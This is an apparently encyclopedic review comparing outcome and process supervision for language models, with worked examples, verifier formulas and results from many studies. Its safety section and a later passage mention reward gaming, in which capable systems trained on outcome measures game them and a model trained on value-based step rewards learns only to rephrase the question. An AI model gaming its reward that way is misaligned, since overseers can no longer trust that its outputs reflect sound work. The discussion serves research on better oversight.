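# Process supervision versus outcome supervision for language models: when checking intermediate steps beats checking finished outputs

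## Checking finished outputs and checking steps: the basic ideas

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of giving feedback on what a large language model writes. Outcome supervision is feedback on the finished output only, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. Process supervision is feedback on the intermediate steps, either every step or a few checkpoints. Developers use both to pick good outputs from among many and to train models. Feedback on steps usually costs more, and it is not obvious when the extra cost is justified, so researchers have compared the two since 2022, mostly on mathematics problems.

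### How a model writes, and what a verifier does

A language model produces text in small units, tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the loop. The model takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. In their example the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once the system has drawn "all", the distribution changes, and "the" stands at 0.77. The probability of a whole text $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is the product of these single draws:

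$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

A prefix is the text a model has written up to some point. Because the model samples each token randomly, it can produce a different solution each time it starts from the same prompt or prefix. A rollout is a completion sampled from the prompt alone or from a prefix.

A verifier is anything that scores an output or a prefix. It can be a teacher, a program that compares an answer with an answer key, or a second language model trained to predict whether a solution is right.

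### One solution, two checks

Take an invented word problem. A bakery bakes 6 trays of 15 rolls. It gives 20 rolls to a café and packs the rest in bags of 10, which it sells at $4 each. The empty bags cost $5 in all. How much money does the bakery have left from the sale after paying for the bags? A model writes:

1. The bakery bakes 6 trays with 15 rolls on each tray.
2. That makes 6 × 15 = 80 rolls.
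3. The café takes 20, which leaves 80 − 20 = 60 rolls.
4. At 10 rolls to a bag, that fills 60 ÷ 10 = 6 bags.
5. At $4 a bag, the sale brings in 6 × 4 = $24.
6. After $5 for the bags, 24 − 5 = $19 is left.

The slip is in line 2, where the product should be 90. The right answer is $23.

An outcome check compares the model's final answer with the correct one. If one is 19 and the other is 23, it returns only "incorrect". A program can do this instantly once someone has supplied the correct answer, which is short. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the length of the human-supplied label as one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a written-out solution.

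A step check marks line 1 correct and line 2 incorrect. Conventions differ on lines 3 to 6, where the arithmetic is right but the starting number is wrong. Uesato and colleagues marked everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stopped labelling at the first bad step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. With this convention, both checks give the same information on a flawless solution, and on a flawed one the step check adds only the location of the first mistake.

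The two checks can also give different results for the whole solution. Suppose line 3 had contained a second error, 80 − 20 = 70. The remaining lines would then lead to $23, and the solution would pass the outcome check despite its two errors. Real models also reach correct answers through faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues print a solution that has the correct final count even though it includes the nonsensical line that a man who changes his face mask several times a day "goes out 6 face masks every day".

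Step labels are expensive because a person has to read each step. Lightman and colleagues found no simple way to automate labelling for competition mathematics, so they hired people. Their training set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labels per solution. Each labeller first had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test. Uesato and colleagues worked on a smaller scale and discarded about a fifth of their annotations because annotators disagreed too often or flagged the problem as ambiguous.

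However, checking a finished output takes less work than checking its steps only when there is an answer key. Without one, a person checking a solution has to read it until they find the first mistake, which is the same work as checking the steps. Lightman and colleagues make this point about domains more complex than school and competition mathematics, where they expect that answer keys will not be easily available.

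Rollouts can be used to check steps without human labels. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes stopping after a given line, letting the model finish the solution several times, and recording how often it reaches the known answer. Suppose that 7 of 8 rollouts from the end of line 1 reach $23, but only 1 of 8 from the end of line 2 does, because the model happens to notice the slip. The drop suggests that the error is in line 2, and nobody has to read the line to find it. Running eight rollouts after each of the first five lines of a six-line solution takes 40 extra completions, so this method replaces human work with computation, and it still requires an answer key.

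### Trained verifiers: ORMs and PRMs

People can't label every output a model will write, so developers train a reward model, or verifier, to predict the labels. The verifier is usually a language model too. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on finished outputs, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) summarizes what each one judges as a question, "Does this answer end up correct?" for the ORM and "Are the reasoning steps sound?" for the PRM.

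In the simplest versions both kinds of model minimise the same loss,

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the model's predicted probability of "correct" at position $i$ and $y_i$ is the label there, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. They differ in where the labels come from. For an ORM in the style of Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the positions are all the tokens of the solution, and every one of them carries the verdict on the final answer. Each token of the bakery solution gets a 0, including those of line 1, which contains no error. For a PRM the positions are the ends of the lines, and the labels are 1 for line 1 and 0 for line 2.

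An ORM of this kind produces scores partway through a solution, so readers cannot distinguish it from a PRM by where the scores appear. Lambert adds that authors have used "ORM" in several ways, with some applying it to any verifier that predicts whether a completion is correct.

A PRM has to combine its step scores into one score before it can rank whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is right. If a PRM gives line 1 a score of 0.98 and line 2 a score of 0.05, the whole solution can score no higher than 0.049, whatever the other four lines score. Taking the lowest step score is a common alternative.

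Process supervision requires solutions to have recognisable steps. Lightman and colleagues first trained their model to write one step per line, only so that a program could find where each step began and ended. In other settings, a step may be a single token, a paragraph of reasoning or an agent's action, such as a computer command.

### Choosing outputs and training models

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of step scores into two groups, and the uses of outcome scores can be sorted the same way.

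At generation time, the model stays unchanged and the verifier helps choose which text to keep. The simplest scheme, best-of-N, generates N complete solutions to the same problem and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program can use a verifier that scores prefixes to build the output piece by piece, accepting or rejecting each piece before the model goes on. The program can also erase the last few tokens and try again.

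In training, the verifier's scores become rewards. The model produces rollouts, the verifier scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the outcome reward for an answer $y$ to a problem $x$ as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier accepts } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

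and the process reward as a sum over the $T$ steps of the solution, with $z_{1:t}$ standing for the first $t$ steps:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t}).$$

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on outcome rewards from an automatic check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a recipe for training open models that replaces the learned reward model with a verification function. The reasoning affects the reward only through the final answer, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) stresses.

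Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, is a popular algorithm that takes the reward for each attempt at a question, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applies it to 16 attempts per question. If 4 of 16 attempts at the bakery problem reach $23, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58 (leaving aside a separate reward for formatting). That number applies to every token of the attempt, as Agrawal, Liu and Huang point out in *VeriGate* (2026), so training discourages line 1 of the flawed solution with the same weight as line 2.

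"Process supervision" can refer to the labels used to train a verifier or to the feedback the generating model receives, and a method can use one without the other. Lightman and colleagues mean only the labels. They trained their PRM on individual steps, but used it to rank finished solutions by best-of-N and did no reinforcement learning on the generating model. This approach may choose better solutions than an ORM would, but it cannot shorten the search, because all N solutions are generated in full before one is selected.

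### From answer verifiers to RLVR

This line of work began in October 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems that take two to eight steps each. They also released verifiers, which score solutions and were trained using only the correctness of final answers. For each problem, the researchers sampled 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest.

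The contrast between process and outcome came into use the following spring through the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) of Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. The essay placed all machine-learning systems on a spectrum, from those built from reasoning steps that people understand and supervise directly to those that developers optimise end to end for a final result. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind adopted this framing and ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task, using GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in May 2023 with a stronger model, many more step labels and a harder problem set, MATH. Other groups then looked for ways to produce step labels without people. Zheng and colleagues list dozens of such pipelines, including Math-Shepherd (2023) and OmegaPRM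 (2024).

Researchers returned to checking outcomes with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Tulu 3* named RLVR in November 2024. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* described a reasoning model whose rewards on mathematics and code came from fixed rules. A program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against test cases. For those tasks the developers used no trained reward model, whether an ORM or a PRM. In 2026 Agrawal and colleagues called RLVR a core driver of progress in reasoning models. Their method uses a PRM only on problems where every sampled solution fails the outcome check.

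### Four arguments for checking steps

The oldest argument for checking steps is that errors compound. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models generating token by token "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. In the bakery problem, the mistaken 80 in line 2 carries through every later line and leads to the answer $19. If most errors behave this way, long outputs are fragile and an early check protects everything after it. The argument is much weaker if models often notice and fix their errors.

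A second argument for checking steps is that it can reduce the computation needed for search. A step check can reject the bakery solution after two lines, before the model generates the other four, and the model can then retry line 2 instead of starting over. Botta and colleagues prove theorems about this by counting how many times a program must call the model before it has an acceptable output. Their theorems assume a verifier that never errs about whether a prefix can still be completed, and any reduction in practice depends on how close a trained verifier comes to that accuracy.

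Step labels might also make learning easier. If the only label is "incorrect", a model or reward model has to learn which of the six lines was wrong. In reinforcement learning, this is called the credit assignment problem. Lightman and colleagues add that most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more "incorrect" label provides very little information. One objection is that a PRM is itself an imperfect model. Agrawal and colleagues warn that it has biases and blind spots that training can exploit.

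The last argument is about safety. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that capable systems trained on outcome measures will eventually find ways to game them. They also want people to be able to supervise work whose outcome arrives too late to help, such as policy decisions or forecasts over decades. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the related argument that step rewards train a model directly to follow reasoning that people endorse, while outcome rewards may reinforce a bad process that happens to end well. For step rewards to work this way, people must be able to tell a good step from a bad one, and the written steps must be related to how the model reaches its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may take place inside the network, where checking the written steps would miss it.

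## What it means for a step to be correct

Checking a step requires a standard of correctness, and line 3 of the bakery solution, 80 − 20 = 60, shows why choosing one is hard. The subtraction is right, but the 80 should be 90, and a model that continues from there will usually reach the wrong amount. Judging a step by its reasoning can therefore give a different result from judging it by the answer it is likely to lead to. Researchers have built PRMs on both standards. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines a PRM as a predictor of whether each step is correct, and mentions in a footnote that other work uses the name for a predictor of eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) takes the second approach, defining a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer given everything written so far.

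### Four standards

A step is locally valid if it follows correctly from what precedes it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or if it does not follow from the earlier text. Line 3 is awkward for this definition, because "60 rolls are left" is false and yet does follow from line 2. The paper gets around the problem by labelling prefixes instead of single steps. With $y = 1$ for a prefix that contains an error and $y = 0$ for one that does not,

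$$y(z_{1:t+1}) \ge y(z_{1:t}),$$

so every prefix after the first error counts as wrong, whatever the later steps look like. Taken strictly as a relation between one step and the text before it, local validity fails line 2 and passes line 3.

Completability looks ahead. Let $A$ be the set of acceptable outputs, and let $s \circ s'$ be the prefix $s$ followed by the continuation $s'$. The ideal process verifier of Botta and colleagues is the function

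$$V(s) = 1 \iff \text{there is some } s' \text{ such that } s \circ s' \in A.$$

This definition does not depend on any model, because one acceptable continuation is enough, however unlikely any model is to write it. If the task is to write a balanced string of six brackets, the prefix "((((" has $V = 0$, because the two remaining brackets cannot close all four open ones.

How strict completability is depends on $A$. If any text that ends in $23 is an acceptable solution, then nearly every prefix of the bakery solution is completable, since the next line can say that the work so far was wrong and start again. If every line must be sound, the prefix stops being completable at line 2. Completability matters most when steps can't be undone. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents that use software tools and may send a mistaken email or delete an essential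 file.

Value brings in a particular model $\pi$. It is the probability that this model, continuing from the prefix, ends with an acceptable output:

$$Q^{\pi}(x, z_{1:t}) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{acceptable output} \mid x, z_{1:t}).$$

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this quantity, the mean reward over the model's continuations, from the "optimal" value, the maximum reward over all possible continuations. When the reward is either 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 if the prefix is completable and 0 if it isn't. A completable prefix can still have a mean reward of one in a million, and the mean for the same prefix can differ greatly between two models.

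Progress is the change in value that a step brings about:

$$\Delta_t^{\mu} = Q^{\mu}(x, z_{1:t}) - Q^{\mu}(x, z_{1:t-1}).$$

Suppose that 6 of 8 rollouts from the bakery prompt alone reach $23, then 7 of 8 after line 1, 1 of 8 after line 2, and none from line 3 onwards. The estimated progress is +0.125 for line 1, −0.75 for line 2, −0.125 for line 3, and zero for the rest. Progress always adds up to the final result minus the starting value, here 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, so it divides the outcome among the steps. Line 3 has negative progress even though its subtraction is right, because it builds on the earlier mistake and makes a correction less likely.

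### Progress under another model

In the formula, $\mu$ is a model that may differ from $\pi$, the model writing the solution. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call $\mu$ the prover and argue that it should differ from $\pi$. They also argue that step rewards should serve the search for an answer, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. They therefore reject the usual view that step rewards should measure mathematical correctness.

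Setlur and colleagues argue for considering progress as well as value with an example from beam search, in which a program extends several prefixes at once and keeps only the best few. In their example, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising prefix, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by value keeps the first and discards the second. They instead rank by value plus a multiple of progress, which gives improving prefixes a better chance of being kept.

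The choice of prover matters because progress is informative only if the prover succeeds more often after some steps than after others. A very weak prover fails from everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from everywhere, so both give nearly every step a progress of zero. Using the writing model as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning, since the standard algorithm already computes that quantity from outcome rewards. Setlur and colleagues suggest a best-of-$K$ version of the writing model. If its verifier always recognises a right answer, its value is

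$$Q^{\text{best-of-}K} = 1 - (1 - Q^{\pi})^K.$$

Suppose the model succeeds 2% of the time after one candidate step and 5% of the time after another, a gap of 0.03. With $K = 4$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.08 after the first step and 0.19 after the second, so the gap widens to 0.11. With $K = 512$, both chances exceed 0.999 and the gap nearly disappears.

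For an idealised form of training, a theorem in the paper guarantees an improvement that grows with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the steps the writing model proposes. The guaranteed improvement shrinks if the prover ranks those steps very differently from the writing model. A prover can therefore be weaker than the model it helps. In the search experiments, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter model more than the larger model did as its own prover. Among best-of-$K$ provers for a 2-billion-parameter model, $K = 4$ beat both 2 and 32. Search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate on MATH than reranking finished solutions with an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

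### Hard cases

The four standards agree on most steps of most solutions. The table shows six cases where they disagree. In these cases, an output is acceptable if its final answer is right, and value and progress are measured under the model that wrote the solution.

| Step | Locally valid? | Completable? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | Yes | Yes | Unchanged | None |
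| 6 × 15 = 80, which the model later corrects | No | Yes | The share of continuations that catch the slip | Negative, but near zero if the model nearly always catches it |
| 80 − 20 = 70, a second error that cancels the first | No | Yes | High | Strongly positive |
| "The answer is $23", a guess with no working | No | Yes | 1 | Strongly positive |
| A sound step into a dead end that the output cannot leave | Yes | No | 0 | Negative, if there was any chance before |
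| "Maybe work backwards from the price" | Nothing to check | Yes | Roughly unchanged | Small, of either sign |

Cancelling errors and lucky guesses are the worst cases for the forward-looking standards. Scoring by progress gives the cancelling error more credit than any sound step. This doesn't matter to someone who wants only the final amount, but it harms anyone who uses the intermediate numbers, such as a baker who orders flour for 80 rolls. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about agents, where one incorrect intermediate step can spoil later behaviour even if the final answer is right.

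Local validity has the opposite weakness, because every step of a solution can be valid without bringing it closer to an answer. Early in their labelling project, Lightman and colleagues let solutions continue from any acceptable step, and some got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable remarks that made "frustratingly slow progress". Rewarding value alone does not prevent this either. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by their value under a strong prover, training produced models that only rephrased the question, because the prover could solve the problem just as well after a restatement. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) accordingly lists validity and utility as separate criteria.

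Exploratory remarks fit none of the standards well. "Maybe work backwards from the price" contains no claim that could be false, and its usefulness depends on what the model does next. Fan and colleagues give such steps their own label in a scheme for agents, where +1 means correct and effective, 0 means neutral or exploratory, and −1 means incorrect or harmful. A failed request to a web address that looked valid gets a 0, so the agent isn't penalized for discovering that the page is gone.

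### Proof assistants: certain validity, unknown completability

The difference between a step that follows from earlier ones and a step that leads toward a solution is clearest in formal mathematics. In the proof assistant Lean, people or models write proofs in a language that a program can check. The writer states a theorem and then gives commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces the current goal with others that would be enough to prove it, and Lean accepts the tactic only if the inference is sound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends mechanical checks of validity, including proof checking, over judgements of plausibility.

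Suppose the theorem is "4 is even or 5 is even". The tactic `left` reduces it to "4 is even", and `right` reduces it to "5 is even". Both tactics are valid, since a proof of either half would prove the whole. After `right`, however, no tactics can finish the proof. This is obvious here, but no algorithm can decide for every goal whether a proof exists. Every step so far in a partial proof of a hard theorem can therefore be verified as valid while nobody knows whether the proof can be completed.

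If a model finishes the proof in even one rollout, the prefix was completable, but failed rollouts don't prove that it wasn't. After a hundred failures, the goal may be false, or it may be true but too hard for that model.

### Labels from people

Outside formal mathematics, developers must get step labels from people, rollouts or another language model, and the standard for a correct step tends to differ between these sources.

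Lightman and colleagues' labellers judged each step on both validity and usefulness. They marked a step neutral if it was appropriate, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to it. They stopped labelling a solution after its first negative step.

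Labelling steps takes mostly human labour, some of which is discarded. The project collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept about 800,000 for training, after removing quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete. Labellers also disagree in good faith. Fan and colleagues had two trained experts label each of 1,000 agent trajectories, and the experts could consult official solutions and labels from three language models. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767.

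### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a "completer", a model that finishes the solution $N$ times from the end of each step. If $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the final answers and $a^*$ is the correct one, the step gets either a soft or a hard label:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

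If the model had written line 2 of the bakery solution correctly, as 6 × 15 = 90, and 6 of 8 rollouts from there had reached $23, the soft label would be 0.75 and the hard label would be 1. The soft label would be below 1 only because two rollouts went wrong later. The flawed line 2, from which 1 of 8 rollouts still reaches $23, has a suitably low soft label of 0.125, but its hard label is also 1.

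The soft label estimates value. The hard label comes closer to completability as $N$ grows, because any prefix from which the model can succeed will eventually produce a success. If the flawed line has a true value of 0.125, it has a 41% chance of getting a hard label of 1 with four rollouts and a 66% chance with eight. This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with theirs 86% of the time at $N = 4$, but agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels with more rollouts.

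The labels were good enough to be useful. Wang and colleagues trained a process reward model on hard labels and used it to choose among 256 solutions by a 67-billion-parameter model. The chosen solutions were correct on 47.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% when an outcome reward model chose.

Rollouts save labour but take a lot of computation. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used about 23,040 hours of A100 graphics processor time to label nearly a million steps with eight completions each, or about 83 seconds of processor time per step. The labels also depend on which model completes the solution. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions using completions from two different models, only 79% of the steps received the same hard label, and agreement was lower on longer solutions.

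Newer models make rollouts less reliable as a test of validity, because they correct themselves more often. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement on only 61% to 67% of steps. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters did worse (63%) than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion (66%). Wang and colleagues had found that larger completers gave better labels, but they tested 2023 models on grade-school problems. Xie and colleagues sort the errors into false positives, where the model recovers from a bad step during the rollout, and false negatives, where it makes a mistake after a good step.

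### Labels from a language model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the solution and marks each step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) told their judge to go through the solution paragraph by paragraph, recalculate where necessary, and stop at the first error. This method tries to measure validity directly, and it takes one reading of the solution instead of eight completions per step.

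Judges tend to be lenient. The one that Zhang and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, recognised 90.9% of the flawless solutions to a set of olympiad-level problems but located the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. On the same problems, a stronger judge, the 2024 reasoning model o1-mini, recognised 91.7% of the flawless solutions and located the first error in 74.8% of the flawed ones. Agent tasks have remained harder. The three models that supplied reference labels to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2, matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps.

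### What rollout labels teach a PRM

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, first tried to build a PRM from rollout labels alone, but it was poor at finding errors. They concluded that they had in effect trained a value model, because rollouts estimate what will happen after a step, while a PRM in their sense should judge the step itself.

To test this, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each of the three sources and measured how well it found errors on ProcessBench, a benchmark where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the model locates the error and the share of flawless solutions that it accepts.

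| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Flawless OlympiadBench solutions accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, the PRM trained on rollout labels rejected more than half of the flawless solutions. On hard problems most continuations fail even from a correct step, which suggests that this PRM learned to treat steps as wrong when the solution was hard to finish from there. On the easy problems of GSM8K, where continuations usually succeed, it had the highest F1 of the three.

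The order reverses when choosing among eight finished solutions. The differences are small, and all three PRMs did slightly worse than a majority vote (66.2%). Still, the reversal makes sense if best-of-N depends on predicting whether the final answer is correct, which is what value estimates. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider value models particularly suitable for guiding a search. Rollout labels are therefore a poor choice mainly for finding mistakes.

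Their remedy is a consensus filter, which keeps a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge place the first error at the same step. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples, and a PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. For the PRM they released, they generated 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million. This 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5.

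Two of their practical findings also follow from the difference between value and validity. When they required more than one of the eight rollouts to succeed before counting a step as correct, the PRM got worse at every threshold they tried. The stricter thresholds apparently discard more good steps on hard problems than they catch bad ones. They also found that the last step's score worked best as the overall score for rollout-trained PRMs in their tests, while the product or the minimum of the step scores worked best for the others. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is valid. If each score is a value, the last one already covers the whole solution, and multiplying counts the same risk repeatedly, so four sound steps with a value of 0.75 each would get a product of 0.32.

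To reduce the false positives, Xie and colleagues use a judge that checks each successful rollout for a passage that explicitly corrects the step in question. If it finds one, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This raised their PRM's F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3, and a training method that gradually revises doubtful labels raised it to 57.4.

Progress labels are another option. They subtract the previous value, which removes some of the effect of a problem's difficulty. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), PRMs trained on progress labels scored 36.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for plain rollout labels. The subtraction works only if scores at different points of a solution are comparable. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a score for coding agents that doesn't meet this condition. Its mean rose from 0.431 at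 step 10 to 0.852 at step 100 of the same attempts, although their final results had not changed. If progress were measured by differences between such scores, an agent would get credit just for taking more steps.

### Where a step ends, and what follows a mistake

Value and completability can be judged for any prefix, even one that stops in the middle of a word, but local validity can be judged only for a unit that asserts something. Most developers working on mathematics use the layout of the text to divide it into steps. Setlur and colleagues split at every new line, and Zhang and colleagues at every blank line. In *AgentProcessBench*, a step is one message from the agent, which may include a tool call.

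How a solution is divided into steps affects the labels. If lines 1 and 2 of the bakery solution were a single step, its progress would be −0.625, and the harmless first line would share that negative score. A step that contains both an error and its correction may show no change in value. Shorter steps locate errors more precisely, but each additional step requires another set of rollouts.

Dividing a solution into steps is harder with reasoning models, because their traces are long and full of short paragraphs. Yang and colleagues found that splitting traces at blank lines broke up single thoughts and produced too many steps to label. They removed the line breaks from about 2,000 traces and had a language model divide the text into self-contained steps. They then fine-tuned a model on the result so that it would mark such steps as it wrote.

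These traces also undermine the rule of labelling steps only up to the first error. Suppose a model writes 6 × 15 = 80, subtracts 20, then corrects the mistake and reaches $23. The first error is in line 2, but the last lines are sound and the answer is right. Under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, every prefix from line 2 onwards is wrong, including the finished solution. If a PRM is trained only on steps up to the first error, its training data contains no examples of a model recovering from a mistake.

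Yang and colleagues tested process reward models (PRMs) on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model had made mistakes and corrected them. The PRM released by Zhang and colleagues accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Math-Shepherd's PRM accepted 79% of the first and 27% of the second.

They propose that after an error, a step that builds on it is also incorrect, while a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach is correct. Under these rules, the subtraction from 80 is incorrect and the recalculation is correct. Fan and colleagues use nearly the same rule for agents, but they also stop penalizing steps once the agent moves to an independent subtask.

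Yang and colleagues had a language model judge steps by their rules, then trained a PRM on 1.7 million of its labels. The new PRM classified individual steps with an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best of the older PRMs. Part of that lead may exist only because the new PRM shares the test set's definition of an error. But it also did better when judged by final answers, which do not depend on any such definition. Choosing among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next-best PRM.

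## Whether early errors compound

The argument that errors compound assumes a model that writes 6 × 15 = 80 in the bakery problem will rarely correct the mistake. The argument is usually presented as a short calculation.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a solution has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. The chance that every step is right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n.$$

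With $p = 0.99$, a six-line solution is flawless 94% of the time, a 100-step solution 37% of the time, and a 500-step solution less than 1% of the time. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who applied it to tokens in a 2023 debate at New York University, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means writing token by token.)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around and ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

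$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The success rate falls to one half after about 7 steps at $p = 0.9$, 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. LeCun's conclusion was pessimistic, but Sinha and colleagues are optimistic about the same curve because, once a model is fairly accurate, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can finish, even though the improvement looks tiny on a short test.

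Step checks also look very powerful under this formula. Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model retries each rejected step. If each retry is as likely to be right as the first try, the error rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.1%, and the length at which half of all attempts succeed rises from 69 steps to nearly 690. An outcome check that only sorts finished attempts leaves that length at 69.

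All of this assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that the model never repairs them. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration. If errors make later errors more likely, long outputs will be correct less often than $p^n$ predicts, and if models repair their errors, more often. If errors cluster on a few difficult steps, the average $p$ doesn't show which steps to check.

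### Whether the error rate stays constant

To test constancy, Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is equally easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, so a wrong total from turn 3 does not count against turn 4.

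Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Accuracy per turn then fell over the task, and even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If accuracy per turn were constant, $p$ would have to be about 0.955 from the start to produce that failure rate.

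The decline in accuracy could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. When all the past answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled history with more errors. Even three models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, got worse as the errors in it increased.

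The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce right answers instead of likely continuations, or the models may be less influenced by earlier turns because the system deletes the reasoning from those turns. They read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. Telling models to verify their previous total worked much less well. It helped one model family in early turns but used up the available context, and the thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while verifying.

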